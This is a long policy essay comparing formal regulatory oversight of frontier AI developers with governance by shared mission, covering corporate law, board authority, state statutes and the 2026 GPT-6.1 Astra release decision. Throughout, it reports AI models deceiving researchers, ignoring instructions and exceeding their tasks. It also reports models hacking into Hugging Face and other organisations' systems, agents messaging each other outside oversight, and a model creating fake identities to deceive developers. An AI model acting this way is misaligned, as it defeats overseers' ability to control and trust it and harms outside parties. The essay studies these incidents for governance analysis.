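# Governing AI Developers: Formal Regulatory Oversight versus Shared Purpose

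## What the two approaches are and who holds power in an AI company

A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are the best known. Such a company has to decide several times a year whether a new model is safe enough to release. Governance of AI developers concerns who makes that decision, what they must consider, and who can overrule them.

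There are two broad ways to restrain the people who make decisions at an AI company. One copies regulation, with written rules and independent checkers. The other relies on a mission that founders, staff and directors share. A third approach borrows from both by building the mission into the company's ownership, as OpenAI has done with the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic with its Long-Term Benefit Trust.

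### One release decision, settled two ways

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it was holding back a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, on safety grounds (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). The company had planned to launch it in October. According to Wall Street Journal reporting summarised in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026), OpenAI held the model back because in internal tests it disregarded instructions, tried to deceive the company's researchers and acted outside the tasks they had set it.

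Regulatory-style controls settle much of this decision before the model exists, and they work the same way whether or not the chief executive cares about safety. Somebody writes down what counts as a failure, such as any attempt to deceive a tester about whether a task is finished. Someone whose pay does not depend on the launch then tests the model. If it fails, a named person or body can block the release, and anyone who releases it anyway pays a fine or loses their job.

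Shared-purpose governance relies on the motives of the people in the company. The researcher who notices the deception reports it without being asked, having joined the company to prevent this kind of failure. The chief executive gives up the October launch because doing so serves the company's purpose, and because colleagues would think less of a leader who went ahead. Nobody had to foresee this failure and write a rule about it, which is an advantage when the failures are new.

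What OpenAI did fits either description. A "bar" suggests a standard fixed in advance. But OpenAI set the bar, ran the tests and read the results, so an outsider cannot easily tell whether its people stopped the launch because of the rule or would have stopped it anyway and cited the rule. The difference would change the decision only in a case where OpenAI had much more to lose by stopping.

A month earlier, OpenAI and Anthropic had answered a similar question differently. Axios reported in *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) that OpenAI paused some model work in August after finding that an earlier model, Astra, posed potentially critical cybersecurity risks. Days before, Anthropic had insisted that its own safeguards were strong enough that it did not need to slow down. OpenAI later said it had halted certain training for two weeks after its models hacked into the AI company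 Hugging Face, then restarted its largest held-back training run on 28 August under new security requirements. It released Astra in early September. Both companies may have been right, since their models and safeguards differ, but each was judging its own safety.

### Formal or informal, inside or outside

Regulatory-style controls must include written rules, an independent checker, the power to stop an activity and a penalty for violations, whether a state or the company itself runs them. A company that publishes rules but lets the launch team judge compliance has only the rules.

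Shared-purpose governance means steering a company mainly through a mission its people share, sustained by hiring, culture and trust. Every company has some rules and some culture, so the dispute is over which should take priority when they conflict.

People often confuse this dispute with a separate one over whether the restraint should come from inside or outside the company. An internal audit is formal but comes from inside, as does a safety framework, which is a developer's published rules on which risks it tests for and what it does when a model crosses a threshold. A statute is formal and comes from outside. A company's habit of hiring people who worry about AI risk is informal and comes from inside. Professional norms are also informal, but they extend beyond any one company, because a researcher who would be ashamed to hide a test result would still feel that way after changing employers.

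Mixing these up leads to bad arguments. *The Promise and Perils of Nontraditional Corporate AI Governance*, by the law professors McDonnell and Rozenshtein (2024), gives several reasons why conventional regulation may struggle with AI. Regulators know less than the companies do, the industry may capture them, research can move abroad, and governments may want the technology for their own militaries. These objections to the state as rule-maker are much weaker when applied to an internal auditor who can block a launch, so someone who accepts all of them could still favour regulatory-style controls.

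OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, a group of directors, is a formal internal control. It has the final say on releasing new models, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 in *OpenAI宣布知名AI末日论者加入董事会 安全审查持续收紧* (2026). Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who joined the committee in September 2026, wrote in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026) that the world should judge all AI developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results".

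### What a board does and whom it serves

Two-thirds of publicly traded American companies incorporate in Delaware, according to Open Casebook's *The Delaware General Corporation Law*, so Delaware's rules matter most. Under the Delaware Code's *Directors and Officers*, a board of directors manages the company or directs those who do, and it normally acts by majority vote. The State of Delaware's *The Delaware Way* explains that in practice the board sets long-term strategy and hires and fires the top executives. Shareholders do not run the company themselves, but they elect the directors, and holders of a majority of the voting shares can usually remove directors without giving a reason.

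A company's charter can give one class of shares the right to elect certain directors, and only holders of that class can then remove those directors without cause. Anthropic's trust picks directors through a special class of shares.

Directors owe duties of loyalty and care to the corporation and its shareholders. Loyalty means acting in good faith for the company's benefit and not their own. Care means informing themselves before they decide. Under the business judgment rule, courts will not second-guess a decision that directors made carefully, in good faith and without a conflict of interest, even if it turned out badly. That leaves a safety-minded board a good deal of room. It could hold back a dangerous model and defend the decision as protecting the company from lawsuits and disgrace.

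In principle, though, the board of an ordinary corporation has to justify safety by what it does for that company's shareholders. In *McRitchie v. Zuckerberg*, a Meta shareholder argued that most investors own shares in many companies, so directors should not pursue profits that damage the wider economy. The Delaware judge dismissed the claim, holding that directors owe their duties to shareholders as investors in that one company (Laster, 2024). The opinion gives pollution as an example of the resulting problem, since a factory profits from a dirty process if the law does not make it pay for the harm. McDonnell and Rozenshtein see AI risk as the same kind of harm, borne by humanity as a whole.

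Under the duty of loyalty, directors may not break the law for profit, and they must make a good-faith effort to see that the company complies with the rules that govern its business. So when a legislature passes an AI safety requirement, obeying it becomes part of directors' duty to the company's own shareholders. Laster also noted that founders who want directors to serve wider interests can write that into the charter.

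Two other legal forms go further in that direction.

| | Ordinary corporation | Public benefit corporation | Nonprofit parent |
|---|---|---|---|
| What directors must serve | The company and its own shareholders | A balance of shareholders' returns, the people the company affects, and a stated public benefit | The organisation's mission |
| Who normally chooses them | Shareholders | Shareholders | The sitting directors |
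| Who can sue if they neglect the mission | Nobody, as there is usually no mission to enforce | Shareholders above a minimum holding | State attorneys general, but no shareholders |

A public benefit corporation, such as Anthropic, is a for-profit company whose charter names a specific public benefit. Its directors must balance that benefit against shareholders' financial interests and the interests of those the company materially affects. The duty is limited. Under the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations*, directors owe no duty to the people who stand to gain from the public benefit. A balancing decision meets the legal standard if the directors were informed and had no conflict of interest, and if at least some people of sound judgment would approve it. Unless the charter provides otherwise, a failure to balance by directors without a conflict of interest does not count as disloyalty.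 This matters because Delaware lets companies excuse directors from having to pay damages for carelessness but not for disloyalty. The company must report to its shareholders on the public benefit at least every two years, but it need not publish the report or have anyone outside certify it.

Only shareholders who together own at least 2% of the company can sue to enforce the balance. If its shares trade on a national exchange, $2 million worth is enough where that is less than 2%. In a private company worth $150 billion, the valuation reported for OpenAI's funding round in 2024, the plaintiffs would need $3 billion of shares. After a stock market listing, they would need only $2 million. Axios described both OpenAI and Anthropic as preparing for expected listings, so far more shareholders may soon be able to sue. However, shareholders have the least reason to complain that a company put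 profit first. Nevada lets its attorney general sue a benefit corporation that drifts from its mission, as the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI risk, noted in a 2025 comparison of developers. Delaware's attorney general has no such standing.

McDonnell and Rozenshtein conclude that the form does little by itself, since a company can use the public benefit as a pretext while pursuing profit. That seems right about what the law requires, but the form does permit directors to turn down revenue for the public's sake. If shareholders object, a director can cite the statute instead of pretending that the choice was about long-term profit.

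A nonprofit has no shareholders. Its directors have duties of care and loyalty, and also a duty of obedience, which Digital Planet, a research programme at Tufts University, describes as an obligation to act in the interest of the organisation's mission. A nonprofit can own a business and let investors put money into that business without giving them control. The Lenfest Institute owns the Philadelphia Inquirer this way. Microsoft had put $13 billion into OpenAI's for-profit subsidiary by late 2023 without being entitled to a board seat. Nonprofit boards are hard to hold accountable, because they typically choose their own successors. If the directors are incompetent or misread the mission, no shareholders can vote them out or take them to court.

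### Having the right to decide and actually deciding

The table covers only formal authority, the legal right to decide. Effective authority is the power to determine what actually happens, with or without that right. OpenAI's nonprofit board used its formal authority to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, but he returned within days.

*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) is the standard economic treatment of this gap, and it calls effective authority "real authority". Its model has a boss with the right to decide and a subordinate who looks for projects to propose. The first example it gives is a board and its management. Neither side initially knows which projects are good, and some are so bad that nobody would pick one without knowing more. Each side can spend effort to find out. If the boss learns the facts, the boss picks the project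 he or she likes best. If only the subordinate learns them, the subordinate proposes a personal favourite and the boss approves it, because guessing would be worse. The boss still has the legal right to decide in that case, but the subordinate has effectively made the decision.

Suppose a board informs itself about one proposal in five, while management is informed about nine in ten. Without any change to the charter, the board's own preference then prevails 20% of the time and management's 72%. In the remaining 8%, neither the board nor management knows enough to act.

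The obvious remedy is for the board to study harder, but that has a cost. Let $E$ be the probability that the boss is informed, $e$ the probability that the subordinate is, and $b$ the subordinate's private benefit from getting a favourite project through. The subordinate keeps investigating until

$$(1-E)\,b = g_A'(e)$$

where the right-hand side is the cost of a little more effort. The left-hand side is the reward, scaled down by the chance of being overruled. As $E$ rises, the reward shrinks and the subordinate does less. A boss who overrules often gets more control over fewer and worse-researched proposals.

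Aghion and Tirole limit this argument against regulatory-style controls to cases where the subordinate's job is to discover what should be done. Where both sides know in advance what counts as wrong, as with embezzlement or tax evasion, more checking improves behaviour. A release decision involves both kinds of question. Overseers can check whether staff ran the required tests and reported the results honestly. But somebody has to find out whether a strange new behaviour is dangerous, and heavy-handed oversight could discourage staff from looking.

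The same boss's side of the model has something to say about shared purpose. Let $B$ be the boss's profit from the boss's own favourite project, and $\alpha$ the fraction of it that the boss can expect from the subordinate's favourite. The boss investigates until

$$(1-\alpha e)\,B = g_P'(E)$$

so the closer the two sides' aims (a higher $\alpha$), the less the boss checks. Aghion and Tirole also find that subordinates tend to withhold information from a boss whose aims differ sharply from theirs, and may share more when the aims are close. A common mission therefore helps a board hear bad news and makes it less likely to go looking for any. That is fine while the mission really is common. In a footnote they suggest how a boss might bring the aims together: through recruitment and training, or through rules that restrict what subordinates may do. These are more or less the two approaches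 to governing AI developers, and in the model they are alternative means to one end.

Several other conditions, including overload and urgency, shift real authority to subordinates even when the boss keeps every legal right. The shorter a product's useful life, the less thoroughly the boss investigates. OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra and two other models in September 2026 and had planned GPT-6.1 Astra for October, a schedule that gives outside directors little time to study each one. Delaware law protects directors who rely in good faith on what officers and experts tell them, although it expects them to read critically. It is harder to say how much these effects matter in practice. Aghion and Tirole offer mostly illustrations and concede that real authority is difficult to measure.

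Their model also leaves out threats to quit, because they assume that whatever the boss chooses leaves the subordinate at least as well off as doing nothing. They add that quitting would belong in the model if the boss's choice could impose a substantial loss. In an AI company it can, since shelving a model or dismissing a popular chief executive may destroy much of the value of employees' shares. A board that is fully informed and legally in the right can then still lose. The outcome depends on each side's outside option, which is the best alternative it has if it walks away.

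The parties who can press on a board in this way, or through a legal power of their own, are:

- **Employees**, who can resign together and take their skills to a competitor.
- **Investors**, who can refuse the next round of money and who, in an ordinary corporation, also elect the directors.
- **Suppliers of computing power**, who can ration or reprice the chips and data centres that a developer needs to train and run its models.
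- **Parent companies**, which can replace a subsidiary's directors. Google DeepMind, for instance, is part of Google.
- **Governments**, which can change the law. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill that reached the US Congress in July 2026, would oblige developers to keep a working means of switching off or slowing down any model they run, according to a news report posted by Rep. Ted Lieu's office.

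## The case for formal, regulatory-style controls

The case for formal controls starts from the fact that most of the people who can pressure an AI company's board make money when it releases a model. The case needs only three premises: a developer gains from risks that other people bear, outsiders cannot verify its good intentions, and it loses ground to competitors if it alone holds back. The argument does not assume that anyone at the company is greedy or careless.

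### Why good intentions may not be enough

Suppose a launch is worth $1 billion to a company that is itself worth $50 billion, and there is a 1% chance that the model does $500 billion of damage. The expected damage is $5 billion, five times the gain, so the launch is a bad bet for the world. But the company can lose at most $50 billion, so its own expected loss is $500 million and its shareholders still expect to profit.

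These numbers are invented, but companies do plan for harm on this scale. OpenAI's main safety framework, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), counts harm as "severe" if it costs hundreds of billions of dollars, or if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people. Lawsuits cannot cover the difference afterwards, because nobody can collect money that a company does not have. This is the main reason to want the power to block a release, in addition to penalties for a bad one.

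Former and current directors of OpenAI argued publicly over the second premise, about checking intentions. Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley had voted to dismiss Sam Altman in 2023 and then lost their seats. In a May 2024 essay for The Economist, *AI firms mustn't govern themselves, say ex-members of OpenAI's board*, they wrote that they had joined the board hoping its unusual structure could be a model for others, but had come to believe that self-governance "cannot reliably withstand the pressure of profit incentives". They said Altman's conduct had undermined the board's oversight of key decisions and safety protocols, and that governments needed to start making rules.

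Two of the directors who replaced them, Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, rejected the account of Altman in the same magazine within days. The new board had hired a law firm, WilmerHale, which interviewed dozens of people, reviewed more than 30,000 documents, and found that the dismissal had not arisen from concerns about product safety or the pace of development. Taylor and Summers added that they had found Altman forthcoming in six months of almost daily contact.

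The reply weakens the essay's account of safety losing to profit, since a board that fires someone over candour has not necessarily found a dangerous product. It weakens the essay's conclusion much less. Two pairs of directors with access to the same company disagreed about whether its chief executive was honest with the board. OpenAI published only a summary of the review that was supposed to settle the matter, so outsiders have little basis for deciding which pair was right.

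Sincere people also miss warning signs. Not For Private Gain (2026), a group that campaigns to hold OpenAI to its charitable mission, has pieced together how OpenAI's models came to break into Hugging Face. In May, OpenAI staff noticed that AI agents from supposedly separate tests were exchanging messages, but did not grasp what it meant. On 27 June the company's responders linked suspicious activity to a cybersecurity evaluation and advised that stopping it "was not required". The monitoring software that reads models' written reasoning was not running on those tests. OpenAI took a week after the attack to realise that its own models were responsible, by which time Hugging Face had disclosed the attack and gone to the police. None of these failures requires bad faith, and until July outsiders could not have told whether the company meant well.

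The people running these companies have themselves made the argument about competition. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in September 2026 that the industry must slow its improvement of its most advanced models. Altman agreed, and leaders of the largest developers said that none of them could slow down alone. When OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra later that month, some users promised to move to Anthropic's models, according to *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026).

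OpenAI's written rules allow it to relax its safeguards if another developer releases a dangerous model without comparable ones. It may do so only if this does not meaningfully raise the overall risk, if it announces the change, and if it remains more protective than the competitor.

A company can hold back on its own, as OpenAI did when it shelved the model and, before that, when it paused other work in August. But it cannot make others hold back, and it gives up more with each competitor that carries on.

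Together, the premises support giving someone who does not profit from the release both a right to see what the company sees and the power to stop the release. Either is of little use without the other. On 28 September the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, reported that in simulations GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks at a higher rate than earlier OpenAI models. For instance, the model created fake identities to deceive software developers. Jackson notes that the model was already on the market. The institute had the skill to find the problem but could only publish its findings.

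### Internal audit and board committees

The three lines model is a standard way for large companies, especially banks, to organise checks on themselves. *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (Schuett, 2023) applies it to AI. The first line is the people who make the product, and they remain responsible for its risks. The second line helps them with expertise and challenges them. The third line is internal audit, which does no operational work. It examines whether the other two are doing their jobs and reports directly to the board of directors, not the chief executive.

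In an AI company, the first line would be the teams that train and ship models, and the second would include the safety staff who design the tests for deception or hacking ability. An internal auditor would check whether staff ran those tests as written, whether anyone dropped a test after a bad result, and whether the version that went on sale was the one they had tested. The auditor would not repeat the tests. An auditor who found in June that the monitors were not running on cybersecurity evaluations would have told the directors. Such reports could give part-time directors back some of the effective authority they lose by knowing less than management.

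Schuett expects that internal auditors could identify ineffective risk practices, give the board a more accurate picture of current risk, and serve as a contact point for whistleblowers. He also warns that internal audit adds friction, that senior management can capture it, and that its success depends on whether individual auditors are skilled enough to recognise ineffective practices. Recognising them is difficult because the field has not agreed on what good practice is.

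Without a third line, a company relies heavily on the second, which managers can reorganise whenever they like. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, in July 2026. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). Managers can also dismiss people. OpenAI fired three safety researchers, who then wrote to its oversight bodies. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni deny leaking to the press and argue that abrupt dismissals for conduct that had been normal a month earlier make their former colleagues afraid to speak. Theirs is one side of a dispute, but it shows a weakness in any internal system, because the checkers depend on information from people whom management can fire.

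Fan and Nguyen (2025), in *Novel Corporate Governance Structures*, propose that states amend corporate law to require every AI startup to have a board committee on AI safety. Its three members would all be independent directors and experts in AI safety. They model it on the audit committee of a listed company, which oversees the accounts and handles complaints about them. The safety committee would keep up with the technology's risks, recommend a compliance framework to the full board, require periodic audits and set up a structure for holding management to the framework.

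Putting this in a statute would prevent a company from abolishing the committee when it became inconvenient. Fan and Nguyen admit that it would cost startups money they need for growth, but judge the danger serious enough to justify it. A bigger weakness is that their committee mostly reviews and recommends, with no explicit power to block a launch that the rest of the board wants. They also suggest that the venture capital industry's trade association could keep the list of candidates, which would leave investors with some influence over who serves on the committee.

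### How a release decision moves through OpenAI

OpenAI already has a committee of this kind, and its written procedure shows where independence enters a release decision and where it does not. Take a hypothetical model that can run a cyberattack from start to finish against a reasonably well-defended target. Under the Preparedness Framework that ability counts as "High", the lower of two danger levels, and sets off the following steps:

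1. Staff report the model's test results, and how well its safeguards work, to the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of OpenAI leaders from different parts of the company.
2. The group can recommend release, ask for more testing, or find the safeguards inadequate and propose stronger ones or a more limited release.
3. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, makes the final decision. That can include accepting whatever risk remains.
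4. The board's Safety and Security Committee can review the decision and demand information about it, and the board can reverse it.

The advisory group is weaker than it appears. OpenAI's leadership appoints the group's chair and members, who serve one year at a time. Leadership can also decide without the group, which OpenAI says "does not have the ability to 'filibuster'". So no one independent of the chief executive has to take part until the fourth step.

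When OpenAI (2024) first announced its safety committee, Altman sat on it and it could only make recommendations to the full board. Under commitments that Delaware's attorney general extracted in 2025, the committee can now halt a release even where the company's risk thresholds would permit it (Delaware Department of Justice, *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization*, 2025). This matters because a committee that could only enforce written rules could not stop a release over a danger the rules didn't cover. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, may not sit on the board of the for-profit company.

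Kolter has testified that the committee twice formally requested a delay to a model, that its requests for more data held up a model on many other occasions, and that nobody pushed back. Not For Private Gain, which reports the testimony, calls it encouraging. The group also points out that the committee consists of part-time directors and that there is no public evidence of dedicated staff to help them. The committee can only veto decisions it knows about, and it is not known whether it had any part in those that led to the Hugging Face attack.

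GPT-6.1 Astra fits awkwardly into this procedure. OpenAI held the model back for deception and overreach, and *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that both were worse than in its predecessor. The framework sets thresholds for biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI that improves itself, but not for deception or overreach. Once a model is dangerous enough in one of those three areas, signs of deception count against the claim that its safeguards are adequate. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, gave the reasons for shelving the model, but Jackson attributes the decision simply to OpenAI, so the public doesn't know who made it.

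### State laws

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, was the first American statute aimed at frontier developers. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish and follow a safety framework, publish a report with each new frontier model, and notify the state of critical safety incidents within 15 days. The law also protects employees who report serious dangers. The attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, which is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company at the $500 million threshold.

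SB 53 largely lets a company decide what its framework promises, then makes those promises enforceable. The effect on OpenAI has been mixed. In May 2026 it published its *Frontier Governance Framework* to comply with the statute and with European Union rules. The new document covers smaller disasters than the older one, starting at 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage from a single incident, and adds harmful manipulation as a risk category. OpenAI also has to reassess it at least once a year and publish the reasons for any important change within 30 days.

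But many of the new document's commitments are weaker than those in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. In that framework, OpenAI promised to stop developing a model that reached the higher danger level, "Critical", until it had specified adequate safeguards. Not For Private Gain found no such commitment in the new document. OpenAI had also said it would work with outside evaluators on models that warranted deeper testing, but it now says it "may solicit" their input. OpenAI says it will keep using the older framework for practices that go beyond the law. Even so, a law that fines companies for breaking their promises gives them a reason to promise less, at least in the document the regulator will read.

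The best-known accusation under SB 53 depends on the wording of such a promise. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without the protections against misalignment that its framework required at that level of hacking ability. OpenAI replied that the requirement applied only to models that could also act on their own for long periods. The framework's text partly supports each side. The column of required safeguards has no such condition, but the neighbouring column, which explains the risk, mentions hacking "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy. Not For Private Gain's critical review of OpenAI's conduct mentions the accusation and records no fine.

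New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and the state has already opened registration for developers. According to *New York RAISE Act* (2026), published by the trade publication The Paypers, developers above the same $500 million threshold must publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours. A first violation can cost up to $1 million.

Illinois is the only one of the three states to require the independent checking that the case for formal controls calls for. Its SB 315, signed in July 2026, also takes effect at the start of 2027, and from 2028 it will require large frontier developers to undergo annual independent audits. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), identified it as the first state law to require such audits.

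A shorter reporting deadline has limited value because the clock starts only when a company learns of an incident. In May and June, OpenAI's staff saw the warning signs but did not recognise them, and a 72-hour deadline would not have helped with that. An auditor might have recognised the signs.

### The White House Accord and proposals for an outside body

The federal government has no comparable statute. It still intervened twice in the summer of 2026 to restrict or delay access to frontier models, first Anthropic's Fable and Mythos and then OpenAI's GPT-5.6, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain*. So the government has some power to stop a release, but officials have been improvising its use case by case.

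On 29 September 2026 AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. In early December 2026 neither deadline had arrived, so compliance could not yet be judged. Oddly, the companies are to choose their auditors a month before the standards are due.

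In *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, Koch (2026), who helps AI whistleblowers, regards the whole approach as self-policing and uses OpenAI's firings as the counterexample. The criticism seems fair on enforcement, since a company that breaks a voluntary commitment mainly risks embarrassment and the government's displeasure. That displeasure may matter to a company that sells to the government.

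An early trial of outside access gives some reason for caution. In September, Amodei and Altman both promised to give outside evaluators the same access as employees. On 16 November OpenAI announced that staff from four safety and research organisations would become "embedded assessors". Many safety researchers told NPR that the programme fell far short of the promise (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026).

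Several more ambitious designs are under discussion, some of them proposed by the heads of the leading developers. Within five weeks in the summer of 2026, Amodei, Altman and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind each published a plan for regulating frontier AI. Axios found that by July they agreed on a good deal. All three wanted outsiders to test frontier models before public release, and a body that sets standards, certifies compliance and can limit access to models it considers too dangerous. They wanted the United States to lead that body and the rules to cover only the few models capable of catastrophic harm.

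They disagreed over who should have the last word:

| | Model | How it would work |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei | The Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft | A federal agency could block a release from its first day |
| Hassabis | FINRA, the body that American stockbrokers fund to regulate themselves under federal supervision | Reviews would start as voluntary and could become a condition of selling in the market |
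| Altman | The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites | A US-led international forum would certify countries and companies, and those that failed could lose access to models and markets |

Hassabis's industry-run body drew praise from both Altman and Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark. The body would be the quickest to set up because it needs no statute at first, but while voluntary, it would have the same weakness as the Accord. As a further step, OpenAI has since proposed that developers agree on a series of capability thresholds and show that adequate safeguards are in place before passing each one (*OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI*, 2026). It has not settled where the first threshold would lie or how a company would pass.

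In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the policy analyst Dean Ball proposes that the government license private bodies to set standards and certify developers that choose to join. In return, a certified developer could not be sued for harm that its customers cause by misusing its models. The government would supervise the private bodies and could revoke the licence of any that did its job badly, which is meant to keep them from competing for clients by being lenient.

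The value of this trade depends on the size of the harm. If a catastrophe would cause damage many times greater than the developer could pay, the threat of lawsuits would not fully deter the developer anyway, so the public gives up little and gains a check before the harm occurs. For a harm of $100 million, which a large developer could easily pay, the public would be giving up an effective deterrent.

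### Testing the controls for a real power to stop

A company can make any of these arrangements sound impressive, so Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest a test. Anyone who claims to control an AI system should be able to supply a named person who owns the decision, the date the arrangement took effect, a number that somebody else can measure, and a stop that someone has used or tested under independent observation. Rosenbacke and colleagues prefer an admission that nobody has stopped anything yet to a description of a process. They care most about the number of decisions that changed after a challenge, since a good system should rarely need the stop.

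OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee does reasonably well as a formal control. Its present powers date from October 2025. Testimony in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI revealed that the committee, chaired by Kolter, had formally delayed model releases twice, but gave no details of when or why. No independent observer has confirmed how those delays went. Individual responsibility is the hardest thing to establish. The committee acts as a group, and the chief executive can hand the release decision to someone else, so nobody outside OpenAI can say who would answer for a particular model.

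SB 53 does worse, even though it is a law and the committee is one company's arrangement. It has a firm date, but its numbers are deadlines and maximum fines, not counts of decisions that changed. The test requires a person, but OpenAI names a legal entity, OpenAI OpCo LLC, as responsible for compliance. The statute also contains no power to stop a release. California's legislators wrote it as a transparency law, and publication can lead to other kinds of pressure. But someone persuaded by the argument for formal controls should regard SB 53 as a first step.

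### Objections

Critics object that AI changes faster than rules can be revised. The objection is sound, but it applies to a company's own rules as well as to a state's. By September 2026 OpenAI had released or was about to release models far beyond anything that existed when it last revised its Preparedness Framework, in April 2025. It had promised to update the document before any model reached the Critical level. Then it treated Astra as critical in cybersecurity before it had written the safeguards for that level, and Not For Private Gain complains that it worked them out as it went. The best response is probably to set in law who must review models and who may halt them, since those roles change slowly, and leave the technical thresholds to a body that can revise them in weeks. A committee that can halt a model regardless of the thresholds is less exposed to this problem than a written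 standard is.

Regulators also know less than the companies they regulate, but this matters less for much of their work. Checking whether a company ran the tests it promised, or whether its monitors were switched on, requires access and persistence more than exceptional expertise. A regulator can also put the burden of proof on the developer and refuse permission until the evidence is convincing. The knowledge gap matters more when a model does something new and someone has to judge how dangerous it is. Even then, the UK institute's work on GPT-6 Astra suggests that a government can hire people who can find serious problems. Companies also have gaps in their knowledge. Rosenbacke and colleagues recount that, after OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched about 141,000 records of its own evaluations and found three cases, later four, in which its models had gained unauthorised access to real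 organisations' systems.

The worry about capture, meaning that the overseer comes to serve the industry it oversees, is harder to answer. It applies most to auditors that companies choose and pay, and to a standards body that the industry funds. Toner and McCauley raised it in their own essay and warned that Altman's calls for regulation might be self-serving. Capture is a reason to prefer auditors assigned by a public body over those hired by the developer, and published findings over private ones. It is a weaker reason to have no outside control, because people with a stake in the launch would then make the decision alone.

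Finally, rules may protect the companies that are already on top. Axios observes that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have the lawyers, security teams and government contacts to get through a complex certification, while startups and open-source developers would struggle. The state laws largely avoid this by setting the threshold at $500 million in revenue. Fan and Nguyen's committee would not, because it would also cover startups with hardly any revenue. An agency on the aviation model is the most worrying case, because the same authority that gives it the firmest power to stop a dangerous release would let the government keep a new competitor out of the market for as long as its review took. Exempting newcomers would not solve the problem if a small company can train a model as dangerous as a large one's, so anyone who wants that power has to accept some loss of competition.

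## The case for governing by shared purpose

OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra partly because the model behaved deceptively. OpenAI's main safety framework has no threshold for deception, so somebody had to notice the behaviour and think it mattered. People who would govern AI developers mainly through a shared mission think safety problems are usually caught this way.

Supporters of governing by shared purpose argue that a rule has to specify a failure in advance, while developers often learn what a new model will do only after training it. The researchers and engineers working on the model usually find out well before any director or regulator. A tester who sees an odd result can spend a week investigating it or just record a pass, and no auditor will know that the tester chose not to investigate. So a company's safety depends heavily on how many of its people want to know what such results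 mean and would speak up if the answer were bad.

Most defenders of governing by shared purpose would keep formal rules, but they want a company to put most of its effort into choosing the right people and keeping their trust. They worry that heavy checking will drive those people away or make them stop caring.

### When common values work better than rules

Ouchi (1979), in *A Conceptual Framework for the Design of Organizational Control Mechanisms*, asked how organisations get people with different aims to cooperate. His main example is a parts distributor where 22 purchasing employees bought about 100,000 different items a year and about 1,400 warehouse employees stored and shipped them. Buyers could learn most of what they needed to know by comparing bids. Warehouse foremen had no such prices, so they had to watch the workers and compare what they saw with written rules.

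The foremen's own work was harder to check, because it was more subtle. So a manager could promote only workers who already cared about the company's aims, and then supervise them less. Ouchi calls this "clan" control, or control through shared values. Hospitals rely on it too. Nobody can measure exactly what each doctor or nurse contributes to a patient's recovery, so their long training teaches values as well as skills.

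Which method suits a task depends on whether anyone can measure the results, and whether anyone knows which steps lead to them:

| | Results are easy to measure | Results are hard to measure |
|---|---|---|
| **The right steps are known** | Check the steps or the results (the Apollo moon programme) | Check the steps (a tin can factory) |
| **The right steps are not known** | Check the results (a fashion boutique) | Rely on shared values (a research laboratory) |

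In the laboratory, nobody can write down the steps that lead to a discovery, and its value may not be clear for 10 or even 50 years. The laboratory therefore hires people trained to care about good science and keeps up customs that reward this, such as tough seminars and journal publication. Ouchi concludes that people who work together must either trust each other or monitor each other closely. If nobody can judge performance, the organisation can tolerate only trivial differences in aims.

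Deciding whether a frontier model is safe enough to release is a lot like the laboratory's problem. No known method guarantees a model that never deceives anyone. Results are also hard to interpret, because a model can behave well for months and then fail in an untested situation. But much of the work around that decision, such as keeping the monitoring software running, is closer to the work of the tin can factory. The theory therefore supports relying on shared values to judge danger, but gives no reason to rely on them for the routine work.

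Ouchi also warns against forcing measurement where it doesn't fit, because people will then do whatever scores well. An AI company that paid its staff for passing a safety benchmark would probably get models that pass it, whether or not the models are safe.

However, clan control needs unusual conditions. Newcomers take years to absorb unwritten values, so growth, turnover and specialisation all weaken it. Ouchi thought these weaknesses made it "all but infeasible" as the central method in modern organisations, whereas he saw bureaucracy as unattractive but able to work almost anywhere. Yet he also suggested that fast-growing technologies might need clan control. If he is right on both counts, AI companies need shared values more than most firms do and will find them harder to keep.

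Alvesson, in *Transaction costs, clans and corporate culture*, examined several case studies and found signs of mechanisms other than those this theory proposes. The theory's account of where rules and measurement fail is therefore better supported than its claim that shared values will fill the gap.

### Why people who share the mission need smaller bonuses

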